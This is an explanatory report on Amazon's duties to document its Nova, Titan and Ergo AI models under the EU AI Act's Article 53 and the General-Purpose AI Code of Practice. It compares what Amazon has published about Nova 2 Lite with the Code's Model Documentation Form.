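# Amazon's model documentation and transparency commitments for Nova under the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

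## What the Code's Transparency chapter requires of Amazon

Amazon develops the Nova and Titan families of AI models, of which Nova is the newer. It sells access to both through Bedrock, its cloud service for building applications on AI models.

The EU's AI Act calls a model "general-purpose" when it can perform a wide range of tasks and companies can build it into many products. The Act puts duties on whoever provides such a model in the EU. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary text that providers can sign and use to show that they meet those duties. The Commission announced the first signatories, including Amazon, on 1 August 2025.

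The Code's Transparency chapter commits Amazon to keeping a detailed record of each general-purpose model it offers in the EU. Amazon must share parts of that record with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of these models, and with companies that build the models into their own AI systems (downstream providers). Amazon has to publish very little of the record, so outsiders can check only a fraction of what it has promised.

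### Article 53 and the Code

The underlying duties come from Article 53 of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, a provider must:

- (a) draw up technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, keep it up to date, and supply it to the AI Office and national authorities on request;
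- (b) make documentation available to downstream providers, good enough for them to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- (c) adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- (d) publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used to train the model, on a template from the AI Office.

Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the documentation for authorities, and Annex XII lists those of the documentation for downstream providers. Points (a) and (b) do not apply to most providers of free and open-source models.

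The Code turns these general duties into specific commitments. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people from industry, academia, civil society and elsewhere took part. The Transparency chapter covers points (a) and (b), and the Copyright chapter covers point (c). The third chapter, Safety and Security, applies only to systemic-risk models, which are those with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The public training-data summary in point (d) has its own template and is not part of the Transparency chapter.

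Kroet (2025) reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI signed alongside Amazon, while Meta refused. The European Commission's page, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists xAI as signing only the Safety and Security chapter but shows no such restriction for Amazon, so Amazon's signature appears to cover all three chapters.

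### What signing changes

The Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on the text. Amazon would have the Article 53 duties even if it had not signed, and would still have them if it withdrew its signature, which the Commission allows at any time.

Signing the Code changes how Amazon proves compliance. In its guidelines for providers, the European Commission (2025) commits to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A provider that does not sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis against the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing can also lower a fine. Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when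 it sets the amount (European Commission, *Article 101*). The guidelines say that the Commission may treat commitments a provider has implemented as a mitigating factor.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Only a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies develop at the Commission's request, provides a legal presumption of conformity. The Code is a stopgap until one exists. The Commission could therefore accept that Amazon, as a signatory, follows the Code and still find that it has infringed Article 53.

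### The chapter, measure by measure

The chapter contains a single commitment, on documentation, and divides it into three measures.

**Measure 1.1** requires Amazon to have documented everything listed in the Model Documentation Form, a standard form in the chapter's appendix, by the time it places a model on the market, meaning when it first makes the model available in the EU. Amazon may fill in the Form or record the same information in another format. It must update the record when relevant facts change, including when it releases a new version of the same model, and keep old versions of the record until ten years after the model went on the market. For a model that reached the EU market in March 2026, Amazon would have to keep every old version until March 2036, even one it replaced in 2035.

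**Measure 1.2** requires Amazon to publish contact information on its website so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request documentation. The AI Office can request any element of the record, or additional information, and sets the deadline. Its request must state a legal basis and a purpose, and can cover only items strictly necessary for its task. Under the chapter, national authorities request information through the AI Office rather than directly from Amazon, typically when they are investigating a high-risk AI system, such as a recruitment tool, that another company has built on Amazon's model.

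Amazon must give downstream providers the parts of the record that the Form assigns to them, and the Form's instructions require it to do so proactively. If a downstream provider needs more information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with the Act, Amazon must supply it within a reasonable time, and no later than 14 days after the request, except in exceptional circumstances. The text does not specify how Amazon must deliver the information. It calls for proactive supply but also provides a contact point through which customers "request access" to the record. A public web page would satisfy both readings, while sending the document only on request would fit the instruction about proactive supply less well.

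Article 53 does not set the 14-day limit, so a late answer would be a failure to follow the Code. To fine Amazon, the Commission would still have to show that the company had breached the Act or one of the Commission's formal requests.

**Measure 1.3** requires Amazon to control the quality and integrity of its documentation, retain it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alteration. The measure encourages signatories to follow established technical standards but names none. It does not call for an outside auditor, so Amazon checks its own documentation unless the AI Office intervenes.

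### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* has eight groups of fields. Each field has boxes showing whether the AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers may receive the information, but no box for the public.

| Group of fields | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of provider and model, release dates, any earlier model it derives from, proof of authenticity | Same as AI Office | Same, without proof of authenticity |
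| Model properties | Architecture, design specifications, input and output types, number of parameters to two significant figures | Same, but only a range for the number of parameters | Architecture, input and output types with maximum sizes, range for the number of parameters |
| Distribution and licences | EU distribution channels, licence, any extra assets such as code or data | EU distribution channels, licence | Channels open to them, type of licence, any extra assets |
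| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable types of AI system | Same as AI Office | Same, plus technical means of integration and required hardware and software |
| Training process | Main stages, design choices and the reasons for them | Same as AI Office | Nothing |
| Training, testing and validation data | Types, sources, curation, how the provider obtained the data, scope, amount to two significant figures, checks for unsuitable data and for bias | Same, but amount to one significant figure | Types, broad categories of source, curation methods |
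| Computation for training | Duration in days, computation to two significant figures, method of measurement | Duration as a range, computation to the nearest order of magnitude, method of measurement | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy for training, computation for running the model, methods of measurement | Same as AI Office | Nothing |

Recipients often get the same fact at different levels of precision. If a model had 73 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), the AI Office could learn that figure, while a national authority or a customer would see only "50B–100B". The Form recommends 20 words on architecture, 100 on design specifications and 400 on the training process, so even a complete Form would be brief compared with a technical report.

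Article 53 expressly includes evaluation results in the technical documentation and entitles downstream providers to a good understanding of the model's limitations, but the Form has no field for either. A customer who wants test scores or known weaknesses has to rely on what Amazon volunteers or use the 14-day request process.

### A customer asks about Nova

A firm that builds a tool on Nova, such as one that ranks job applicants, is a downstream provider. If it asks Amazon for documentation, it is entitled to the model's name, version, release dates, accepted input size and approximate parameter count, given as a range, along with a short description of its architecture. Amazon must also supply the acceptable use policy, the intended uses, the type of licence and instructions for integrating the model. The firm should also learn whether the training data included text, images, audio or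 video, what broad categories of source it came from, such as web crawling, user data or licensed private datasets, and how Amazon cleaned and processed it.

Amazon does not have to tell firms that build products on Nova the exact number of parameters, the amount of training data, the computation and energy used in training, or the reasons for its design choices. These firms do not need this information to build their products.

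The firm's follow-up questions are harder to sort. If it asks how reliably Nova handles Dutch, Amazon should reply within 14 days, because the answer directly concerns the model's limitations in the firm's own product. If it asks what Amazon did to detect bias in the training data, it is asking for information that the Form reserves for authorities. The firm still has a good argument for an answer, because the Act classes tools that filter job applications as high-risk and will impose duties on the firm itself. Amazon may respond that its methods are a trade secret. The Act and the Code both protect trade secrets, but neither specifies how much a provider must reveal when a customer needs the protected information. A description of the methods that omits the technical detail would probably satisfy both sides.

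A firm that gets no satisfactory answer can lodge a reasoned complaint with the AI Office. A regulator can also seek the information, though this route is slower. If the Dutch authority were investigating the recruitment tool and could not get the information it needed about Nova, it could ask the AI Office to enforce access, and the AI Office would have 30 days to supply whatever it considered relevant. The authority would have to keep that information confidential, so the firm might never see it.

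### Who can check what

The AI Office can see the most, but only on request. Signatories do not file the Form automatically, so Amazon could hold a complete record that nobody outside the company has read, or an incomplete one that nobody has noticed. Customers can see less, though they can test whether Amazon answers and how fast. Under Oliver and Bommasani's introductory note, every recipient of information from the Form must respect its confidentiality, so customers cannot simply pass on what they learn.

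Under the chapter, signatories "are encouraged to consider" whether they can disclose the documented information to the public, in whole or in part. Amazon could publish nothing from the Form and still comply with the Code. Article 53 does require Amazon to publish the training-data summary, so anyone can check whether it exists and follows the template. Anyone can also check whether Amazon has posted contact information. For other information about Nova, the public depends on what Amazon chooses to release.

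There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A rival that knew the sources and amount of training data, the computation used and the reasoning behind a model's design could copy the approach without paying for the experiments that produced it. Detailed knowledge of how a model works could also help someone attack it. The Commission's guidelines cite public safety and security, as well as trade secrets, as grounds for keeping the information the Commission obtains confidential. Confidentiality may even improve the record, since a company is more likely to be frank with a regulator that cannot publish its answers.

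As a result, researchers, journalists and rights holders cannot verify compliance and have to trust the AI Office to do it for them. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead the negotiations on the Act, argued that the credibility of the EU's framework now depended on the AI Office's "robust oversight" and on continuing dialogue with civil society.

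The case for secrecy is much stronger for some fields than for others. Exact figures for data and computation go only to the AI Office, and publishing them would give competitors information they lack. But any European company that builds on Nova through Bedrock is entitled to the fields for downstream providers, even if it competes with Amazon elsewhere. Information shared with so many firms is hardly secret, so publishing it would do Amazon little harm.

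### Dates, powers and fines

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce the duties. It also promised to be lenient with signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment and to treat them as acting in good faith.

That year ended on 2 August 2026, when enforcement began, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office has since opened a channel for complaints from downstream providers and a tool that lets people who work with a provider report violations securely. This tool could matter a good deal for documentation, since employees are among the few people who might know that a record is missing or wrong.

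The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require corrective measures up to and including a recall, and impose fines. Fines are capped at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amazon's turnover runs to hundreds of billions, so its cap is the 3% figure, or €3 billion for every €100 billion of turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request is itself a ground for a fine, so Amazon has a strong reason to keep its records accurate even if nobody has yet asked for them.

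The guidelines describe a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", so large fines are unlikely to be the first step. For the most advanced models, the AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions with the provider.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, amended the AI Act but did not change this timetable. Law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), lists delays for high-risk AI systems but none for providers of general-purpose models. The marked-up Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) retains the August 2025 start and the August 2027 deadline for older models, and the Commission's consolidated text shows no amendment to Article 53.

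Two of the changes still affect Amazon. The high-risk rules for products like the Utrecht firm's recruitment tool now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, so until then such customers have a weaker claim that they need extra information from Amazon to comply. The Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so the office will usually supervise both Nova and the products Amazon builds on it.

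## Which Amazon models the duties cover, and from when

Amazon must document every general-purpose model it has placed on the EU market. The duties apply either now or from 2 August 2027, depending on when Amazon placed the model there. Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic, which Amazon released in December 2025, are the clearest cases of models it must document now. Amazon has until August 2027 to document the first generation of Nova, part of which it is already phasing out.

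### The tests

The Act defines a general-purpose model by how many tasks and products it suits, without setting a numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. According to the Commission's summary of the guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate either language (as text or audio) or images or video from text.

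That compute threshold is low. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). On that estimate, a model with 10 billion parameters passes 10^23 operations after about 1.7 trillion tokens, which is modest for a commercial language model. Image generators are often much smaller, so Titan Image Generator or Nova Canvas could fall below the threshold.

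The test is only indicative, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition even if its training used 10^24 operations. Nova Sonic and Nova 2 Sonic also take in speech, but they hold conversations on any subject, so this exception is unlikely to cover them.

Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free. Under the guidelines, this includes offering access through a cloud service and posting a model for download. The location of the servers is probably not decisive, since a firm in Lyon that calls a model running in Virginia is still using it in the EU.

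Article 111 of the Act sets the transitional rule for models placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The rule applies to each model separately, so having older models on sale does not give Amazon extra time for a new one. Under the guidelines, Amazon need not retrain older models, and if information about their training data is missing or would be disproportionately hard to recover, it can disclose and justify the gap.

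Which deadline applies depends on whether a model counts as new. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training, and the same provider's later work on it counts as part of the same model. If Amazon improved Nova Pro in 2026 without a new run, the improved version would keep the 2027 deadline. Amazon probably could not claim that deadline for Nova 2 Lite. AIAL's *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, classes it as a new model rather than a fine-tuned one. It also records that Nova 2 Lite has a public training-data summary. Only general-purpose models need one, so Amazon appears to accept that Nova 2 Lite is covered.

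### Amazon's models

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud division that runs Bedrock, lists the company's own Bedrock models on a page titled *Amazon*. The table draws on the April 2026 version of that page and on later reports of models Amazon has retired or released. It assumes that the language models exceed the compute threshold and that European customers could use each model from about its release date. A model that Amazon announced before August 2025 but first offered in the EU afterwards would lose the extra time.

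| Model | Release date | Status | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan text models | 2023–2024 | Titan Text Large on the April 2026 list | From 2 August 2027 |
| Titan Image Generator G1 v2 | 2024 | On the April 2026 list | From 2 August 2027, if above the compute threshold |
| Titan embedding models | 2023–2024 | On the April 2026 list | Probably none |
| Nova Micro, Lite and Pro | December 2024 | Active in September 2026 | From 2 August 2027 |
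| Nova Canvas and Reel | December 2024 | Winding down since July 2026 | From 2 August 2027, if still supplied and above the compute threshold |
| Nova Sonic | April 2025 | On the April 2026 list | From 2 August 2027 |
| Nova Premier | April 2025 | Winding down since July 2026 | From 2 August 2027, if still supplied |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | October 2025 | On the April 2026 list | Probably none |
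| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025 | Active in September 2026 | Since EU launch |
| Nova 2 Sonic | 2 December 2025 | Active | Since EU launch |
| Nova 2 Pro | December 2025, preview only | Not on the April 2026 list | Depends on whether the preview counts |
| Nova 2 Omni | December 2025, preview only | Winding down since July 2026 | Depends on whether the preview counts |
| Nova 2.5 Sonic | April 2026 or later | Newer than the April 2026 list | Since EU launch |
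| Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Available | Since launch; open-source exemption unlikely |

Amazon supplies both December 2025 models in the EU. AWS can keep European requests to Nova 2 Lite within six EU locations, including Stockholm and Milan, and AWS's *Nova 2 Sonic* page shows that model running in Stockholm. The launch dates in the table are worldwide. Even if Amazon opened EU access some weeks later, both models reached the market after August 2025 and get no transition period.

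The duties cover Nova 2.5 Sonic whether it is a new model or a new version of Nova 2 Sonic. Amazon has to update the record it must already keep for Nova 2 Sonic if this is a new version, or create a separate record if it pre-trained the model from scratch.

### Embedding models

An embedding model turns a text or an image into a list of numbers, with similar items getting similar lists. Companies use these lists for search, recommendation and sorting. Because the model does not generate text or images, it fails the guidelines' test regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

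The Commission seems unlikely to treat embedding models as covered, because it would have to make an exception to its own test. They are arguably within the Act's definition, which does not mention generated content, and companies build embeddings into many products. But an embedding model performs one operation, and other software does the searching or sorting.

An Amazon customer that ranks job applicants by comparing embeddings of their CVs with a job description probably has no right to documentation under Article 53, but one that ranks them with Nova 2 Lite does.

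### Models in preview

Amazon introduced Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni in December 2025 as previews for some customers. The Act exempts models used for research, development or prototyping, but only before they are placed on the market. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product law, says that handing over pre-production units for testing does not count as placing them on the market.

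A preview that a few customers use to report faults to Amazon fits that description. It fits less well if customers pay for the preview or run their own products on it, since commercial supply counts even when it is free. The label "preview" should not exempt a model by itself, because a provider could otherwise avoid the duties indefinitely by never announcing a general release. To judge whether the previews count, outsiders would need to see the preview terms and know whether any EU customer had access. If the previews do count, Amazon has owed documentation since the first EU customer got access, because both models came too late for the transitional rule.

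### Nova Forge and modified models

Amazon's Nova Forge service, launched in December 2025, lets customers train their own variants of Nova. They can start from a partly trained version of the model and mix their own data with Amazon's. Amazon remains the provider of the original model, but a customer who changes it enough becomes the provider of the variant.

The guidelines set the threshold at one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the customer cannot find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is instead one third of 10^23 operations (about 3.3 × 10^22), or one third of 10^25 if the original is a systemic-risk model.

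Suppose a customer trains a Nova variant with 20 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the training takes 2.4 × 10^22 operations, which is below the fixed threshold. Training on 300 billion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^22 operations, which is above the threshold, and the customer would become a provider once it placed the variant on the EU market. Its duties would cover only the modification, so it would have to document its own training and publish a summary of the data it added, but not reconstruct Amazon's record.

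Secrecy about Nova's compute can therefore disadvantage customers. If Amazon had used 3 × 10^24 operations to train the original model, the correct threshold would be 10^24, thirty times higher than the fixed one. Customers do not get the compute figure through the Model Documentation Form. But a Forge customer needs to know whether it is above the threshold to comply with the Act, so it has a good case for asking Amazon under the Code's 14-day rule. Amazon could answer without revealing the figure by confirming only whether the customer's training run used more than one third of the original model's compute.

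### The 2026 wind-down

In July 2026 Amazon began phasing out most of the Nova line, including Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026), drawing on reporting by Business Insider, reports that these models are no longer a development priority but that Amazon still supports them for existing customers. Amazon is moving the money and staff to a new group, Frontier Model Research, led by Pieter Abbeel.

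In September 2026, the reference page *Amazon models* listed Premier as "legacy" and Pro, Lite, Micro and Nova 2 Lite as active. AWS uses a separate label, "end-of-life", for models it has withdrawn.

If existing customers can still use Premier on 2 August 2027, Amazon is still supplying it, and those customers are downstream providers like any others. Amazon would then have to give them the documentation and publish a training-data summary, even if it had refused new customers for a year. The transitional rule has no exemption for models that their providers have stopped improving.

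If Amazon withdraws Premier completely before that date, it is less clear whether it must still document the model. The more natural reading is that it would not have to, since there would be no customers to inform and no product for the AI Office to supervise. But Article 111 covers models that "have been placed on the market", which could also be read to include models no longer on sale. Amazon would then have to document Premier by August 2027. The Code's ten-year retention rule would not help much, because it only requires Amazon to keep existing documentation, and Amazon might never have had to create any for Premier.

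Amazon could therefore lawfully avoid documenting Premier, Reel and Canvas by switching them off in time. There is no evidence that it is retiring them for this reason, and the move to a single large model explains the decision well enough. Still, retiring them without documentation would leave the AI Office with no record of models that European companies may have built into products and used for two years. Amazon cannot avoid documenting Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic this way, because the duties for those models have already begun. It must keep their records for ten years after release even if it withdraws them.

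### Ergo and the open-source exemption

The new group's first model is Ergo, which Amazon (2026) describes as an open-weight model for software engineering and other multi-step work. "Open-weight" means that anyone can download the trained parameters. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Amazon Ergo* that the model has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. European users contract with an Amazon company in Luxembourg, and AWS offers the model from its EU regions, so Amazon has placed it on the EU market.

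A model is exempt from Article 53's two documentation duties if its provider releases it under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it, and publishes its weights and information on its architecture and use. This open-source exemption does not cover systemic-risk models.

Ergo's licence probably disqualifies it from the exemption. According to Cornelißen, users may modify, redistribute and sell the model and use it commercially. But a company that offers Ergo to others through a hosted service needs a separate contract with Amazon if its group's total revenue exceeds $20 million in twelve months. The Commission's guidelines list requiring a separate commercial licence for specific uses as an example of a term that disqualifies a model. The exemption depends on what the licence allows, and this one withholds a commercial use from a whole class of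 firms, even if, as Amazon could reply, the clause affects only hosting companies.

The licence's other restrictions are easier to defend because the guidelines accept proportionate limits aimed at safety. They ban fraud, attacks on other people's systems and deliberate removal of the model's safeguards. Amazon also charges for Ergo on Bedrock, where KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* notes that ordinary AWS terms replace the open licence. That should not matter, because the free download remains available.

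The systemic-risk condition turns on compute. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. For Ergo, the sum is:

- 6 × 55 billion = 3.3 × 10^11 operations per token
- 10^25 ÷ (3.3 × 10^11) ≈ 3 × 10^13, or about 30 trillion tokens

At 15 trillion tokens, the same calculation gives 5 × 10^24, half the 10^25 threshold. Later training stages also count, so Ergo could reach 10^25 with fewer than 30 trillion tokens of pre-training. Neither the benchmark, speed and cost figures in Amazon's announcement nor Cornelißen's account includes a token count or a compute total, so they don't show whether Ergo reached 10^25. Ergo almost certainly passed the lower threshold of 10^23, which would take about 300 billion tokens.

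Even with a valid exemption, Amazon would still need a copyright policy and have to publish a training-data summary, which was due when Ergo came out. Cornelißen lists Amazon's announcement, the licence and two model cards among the sources for the release, but no training-data summary. This is weak evidence that no summary exists, because Amazon could have put it inside a model card or elsewhere on its website.

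## What Amazon has published about Nova, measured against the Model Documentation Form

Amazon has published most of the information about Nova 2 Lite that the Model Documentation Form intends for downstream providers. The main gaps are the model's size, which Amazon does not give even as a range, and the methods it used to clean and process the training data. Amazon has published very little of the information that the Form reserves for authorities, such as the amount of data, computation and energy used in training. These gaps do not show that Amazon has broken the Code, because the Code does not require it to publish any field.

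### What "complete" can mean

There are three ways in which Amazon's documentation could be complete:

- Amazon has recorded every field privately. The Code requires this, but only Amazon knows whether it has done so, unless the AI Office requests the record.
- Every recipient can obtain the fields it is entitled to. The Code requires this too. A customer can test its own share by asking Amazon, but cannot test what the AI Office would get.
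- Every field is public. Anyone can test this, but the Code does not require it.

Public documents therefore set a minimum: customers already have whatever Amazon has published, and the gaps are what they would have to request.

### Nova 2 Lite, field by field

Nova 2 Lite makes a good test case because the duties already apply to it. Three documents describe the model:

- AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025) is the model's AI Service Card, a public document on its intended uses, limits, design and testing.
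- The Nova 2 technical report, by Amazon, gives test results for the whole Nova 2 family.
- AWS's Bedrock model card is a reference page for developers.

The table uses the Service Card as it stood in May 2026. It leaves out the training-data summary and the Nova User Guide, where AWS sends customers for size limits and integration steps. "Not found" means the information is in none of the three documents.

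| Field | Owed to customers | Status | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's legal name | Yes | Partly public | Brand names only |
| Model name, release date | Yes | Public | Nova 2 Lite, 2 December 2025 (model card) |
| EU release date | Yes | Not found | One launch date, with no separate date for the EU (model card) |
| Earlier models it derives from | Yes | Not found | – |
| Proof of authenticity | No | Public | Web address of the service, which the Form accepts as proof (model card) |
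| Architecture | Yes | Public | "Transformer-based" (Service Card) |
| Design specifications | No | Partly public | Steps for handling a prompt, with few reasons for the design (Service Card) |
| Number of parameters | As a range | Not found | – |
| Inputs | Yes | Partly public | Text, images and video, up to 1 million tokens, with no limit given for image size (Service Card) |
| Outputs | Yes | Public | Text, up to 64,000 tokens (model card) |
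| Distribution channels, type of licence | Yes | Public | Bedrock, under AWS's customer agreement (Service Card) |
| Extra assets | Yes | Partly public | Some test data (technical report) |
| Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable AI systems | Yes | Public | All three (Service Card) |
| Means of integration, hardware, software | Yes | Public | Supported interfaces (model card), no hardware needed (Service Card) |
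| Training process | No | Partly public | Main stages (Service Card) |
| Reasons for training choices | No | Not found | – |
| Types of training data | Yes | Not found | – |
| Sources of training data | Broad categories | Partly public | One sentence (Service Card) |
| Data curation methods | Yes | Not found | The word "curated", without methods (Service Card) |
| Scope of the data | No | Partly public | A warning that coverage is uneven (Service Card) |
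| How Amazon obtained the data, amount, checks for unsuitable data and bias | No | Not found | – |
| Training time and computation | No | Not found | – |
| Training energy, computation for running the model | No | Not found | – |

Some rows combine several fields. If each field is counted separately, the Form lists 21 items for downstream providers. For Nova 2 Lite, 12 are public, four are partly public and five are missing.

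Amazon could supply most of the missing items with a line of text or a ticked box. The parameter range matters most, because customers can use it to judge what kind of model they are buying, but it may be too wide for some purposes. For example, one range on the Form is 15 to 50 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 200 billion tokens would take between 1.8 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^22 operations. The fixed threshold at which a customer becomes a provider, about 3.3 × 10^22, falls within that range, so a Nova Forge customer would need a more exact parameter count to know whether it had crossed the threshold.

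### Intended systems and data sources

AWS says customers can build Nova 2 Lite into "an array of systems such as conversational assistants", content moderation, agentic and predictive systems, cybersecurity, and human-AI collaboration. Four of these six examples also appear, in the same order, in the European Commission's instructions for the corresponding field of the Form. Amazon very probably wrote this passage with the Form in mind, and may be using the Service Card to give customers the part of the documentation intended for them. That would be a sensible way to meet the requirement to supply it proactively.

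The list is too broad to help much with a particular product. A firm that ranks job applicants could call its tool a predictive system, but the Service Card does not mention recruitment. AWS tells customers whose products make consequential decisions to assess the risks, test their own systems and add human oversight. It also warns against relying on the model for professional advice in medicine, law or finance.

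On training data, the Service Card lists "licensed and proprietary data, open source datasets, and publicly available data where appropriate". The Form has boxes for web crawling, private datasets from third parties, user data, public datasets, synthetic data and data collected by other means. Licensed data and open source datasets fit these boxes easily. "Publicly available data" could mean pages that Amazon crawled or collections that others assembled, and "proprietary data" could include user data from Amazon's other businesses. The only user data that AWS rules out using for training is the prompts and answers that pass through Bedrock. The quoted list does not mention synthetic data.

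Amazon has been more specific about an older model, Nova Premier. The *Amazon Transparency Report*, published by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, contains Amazon's answers to 100 questions about that model. Amazon says it acquired data through licensing, crawling, synthetic generation and human annotation, and that it filtered the data, removed duplicates and enriched it, for example by adding metadata. A similar answer for Nova 2 Lite would largely fill two of the gaps in the information Amazon owes customers, so trade secrecy is not a convincing reason for leaving them open.

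### Test results and known weaknesses

Amazon publishes many test results, although the Form has no field for them. In the technical report, Nova 2 Lite scores 80.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, and 91.0% on the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Amazon also publishes the prompts it used for several of the public tests, so an outsider with access to Bedrock could roughly repeat those tests.

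Outsiders cannot repeat the safety tests behind the Service Card's percentages, because all of them use Amazon's proprietary test sets:

- Nova 2 Lite gave safe responses to over 98% of 6,400 prompts designed to elicit harmful content, which leaves up to 128 unsafe responses.
- With its filters, it gave safe responses to over 95% of 8,500 toxic prompts, which leaves up to 425 unsafe ones.
- It gave safe responses to 95.8% of 1,400 prompts designed to elicit bias, which leaves about 59 unsafe ones.

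Without seeing the prompts, nobody outside Amazon can judge how hard the tests were or what Amazon counted as safe. The results are also hard to compare across models. Nova Premier's Service Card reports safe responses to over 90% of 2,400 harmful prompts. Nova 2 Lite's figure is higher, but it comes from a different set of prompts, so it does not establish that Nova 2 Lite is safer. The recruitment firm would learn little from the bias result, since a model can refuse to produce stereotypes and still rank applicants unfairly.

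In its Nova 2 report, Amazon names its tests for the most serious risks but gives no scores. It tested whether Nova 2 Lite could help people make weapons of mass destruction, attack computer systems or automate AI research. Outside assessors took part, including METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. Amazon concludes that the model is below Amazon's danger thresholds. Amazon published scores for Nova Premier, including 0.84 on a test of biological knowledge relevant to weapons, so readers have less evidence to check its conclusion about Nova 2 Lite than they had for Nova Premier.

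The Service Card is more useful on languages. The model supports over 200 languages but is optimised for 15, and AWS intends its guardrails for those 15 only. Seven of them are among the EU's 24 official languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Dutch. A company building a product in Polish or Swedish can therefore tell that it needs to do extra testing. The card doesn't state how accurate the model is in Dutch, so a Dutch company would have to ask Amazon.

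### Where to ask for more

The Service Card gives one contact address related to the Code, gpai-models@amazon.com, which AWS offers to rights holders with complaints about Amazon's commitments under the Copyright chapter. The Transparency chapter separately requires contact information for documentation requests, but none of the three Nova 2 Lite documents provides any. They also do not mention a page where downstream providers can obtain the documentation, or any request that Amazon has granted or refused.

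The Service Card's lack of a contact for documentation requests does not establish a breach, since Amazon may have published one elsewhere on its website. The lack of recorded requests is even weaker evidence of a breach, because Amazon has no duty to publish them. But customers are likely to look for a contact in the Service Card, and Amazon could fix the problem by adding a sentence saying that they can use the existing address for documentation requests. Until it does, a customer would be wise to write to both that address and its AWS account manager, and to keep a dated copy in case Amazon misses the Code's 14-day limit.

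Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (31 October 2025) contains the company's answers to a questionnaire on advanced AI that the OECD publishes for the G7's Hiroshima process. Amazon writes that it gives enterprise customers "more detailed information about our risk management practices" through direct communication and support channels. This shows that Amazon shares some information privately, but not that the information includes the Form's fields or that smaller customers can get it.

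The report adds little else that the Form covers. In the questionnaire, Amazon answers the question about training data sources by referring readers to its Service Cards and technical documentation, which for Nova 2 Lite means the single sentence quoted above. Its answer on reducing harmful bias in data collection largely repeats the Service Card's general description of how Amazon trains and filters its models. On energy, Amazon reports that AWS data centres have a power usage effectiveness of 1.15, meaning that they use 0.15 units of electricity on cooling and other overheads for every unit that reaches the computers. The figure covers AWS as a whole, so it does not show how much energy went into training Nova.

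The Hiroshima report is mainly about Nova. Its only mention of the older Titan family concerns the Titan image generator, which attaches a record of origin to its images. The report therefore gives no basis for comparing Titan's documentation with Nova's.

### Stanford's transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares what 13 AI companies disclose about their main models. Each company could earn one point on each of 100 indicators: 34 on the resources used to build the model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. Amazon and six other companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six. They then scored the companies and gave them a chance to clarify their answers.

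The average score was about 41. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Amazon's individual marks for Nova Premier add up to 39, and Wan and colleagues report that the company's score fell two points from 2024. They place Amazon in the middle group of seven companies. It appears to rank sixth overall, behind IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Anthropic and Google.

Amazon did much better on the model and its use than on how it built the model:

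| Part of the index | Amazon's points | Available |
|---|---|---|
| Resources used to build the model | 6 | 34 |
| The model itself | 15 | 30 |
| Distribution and use | 18 | 36 |

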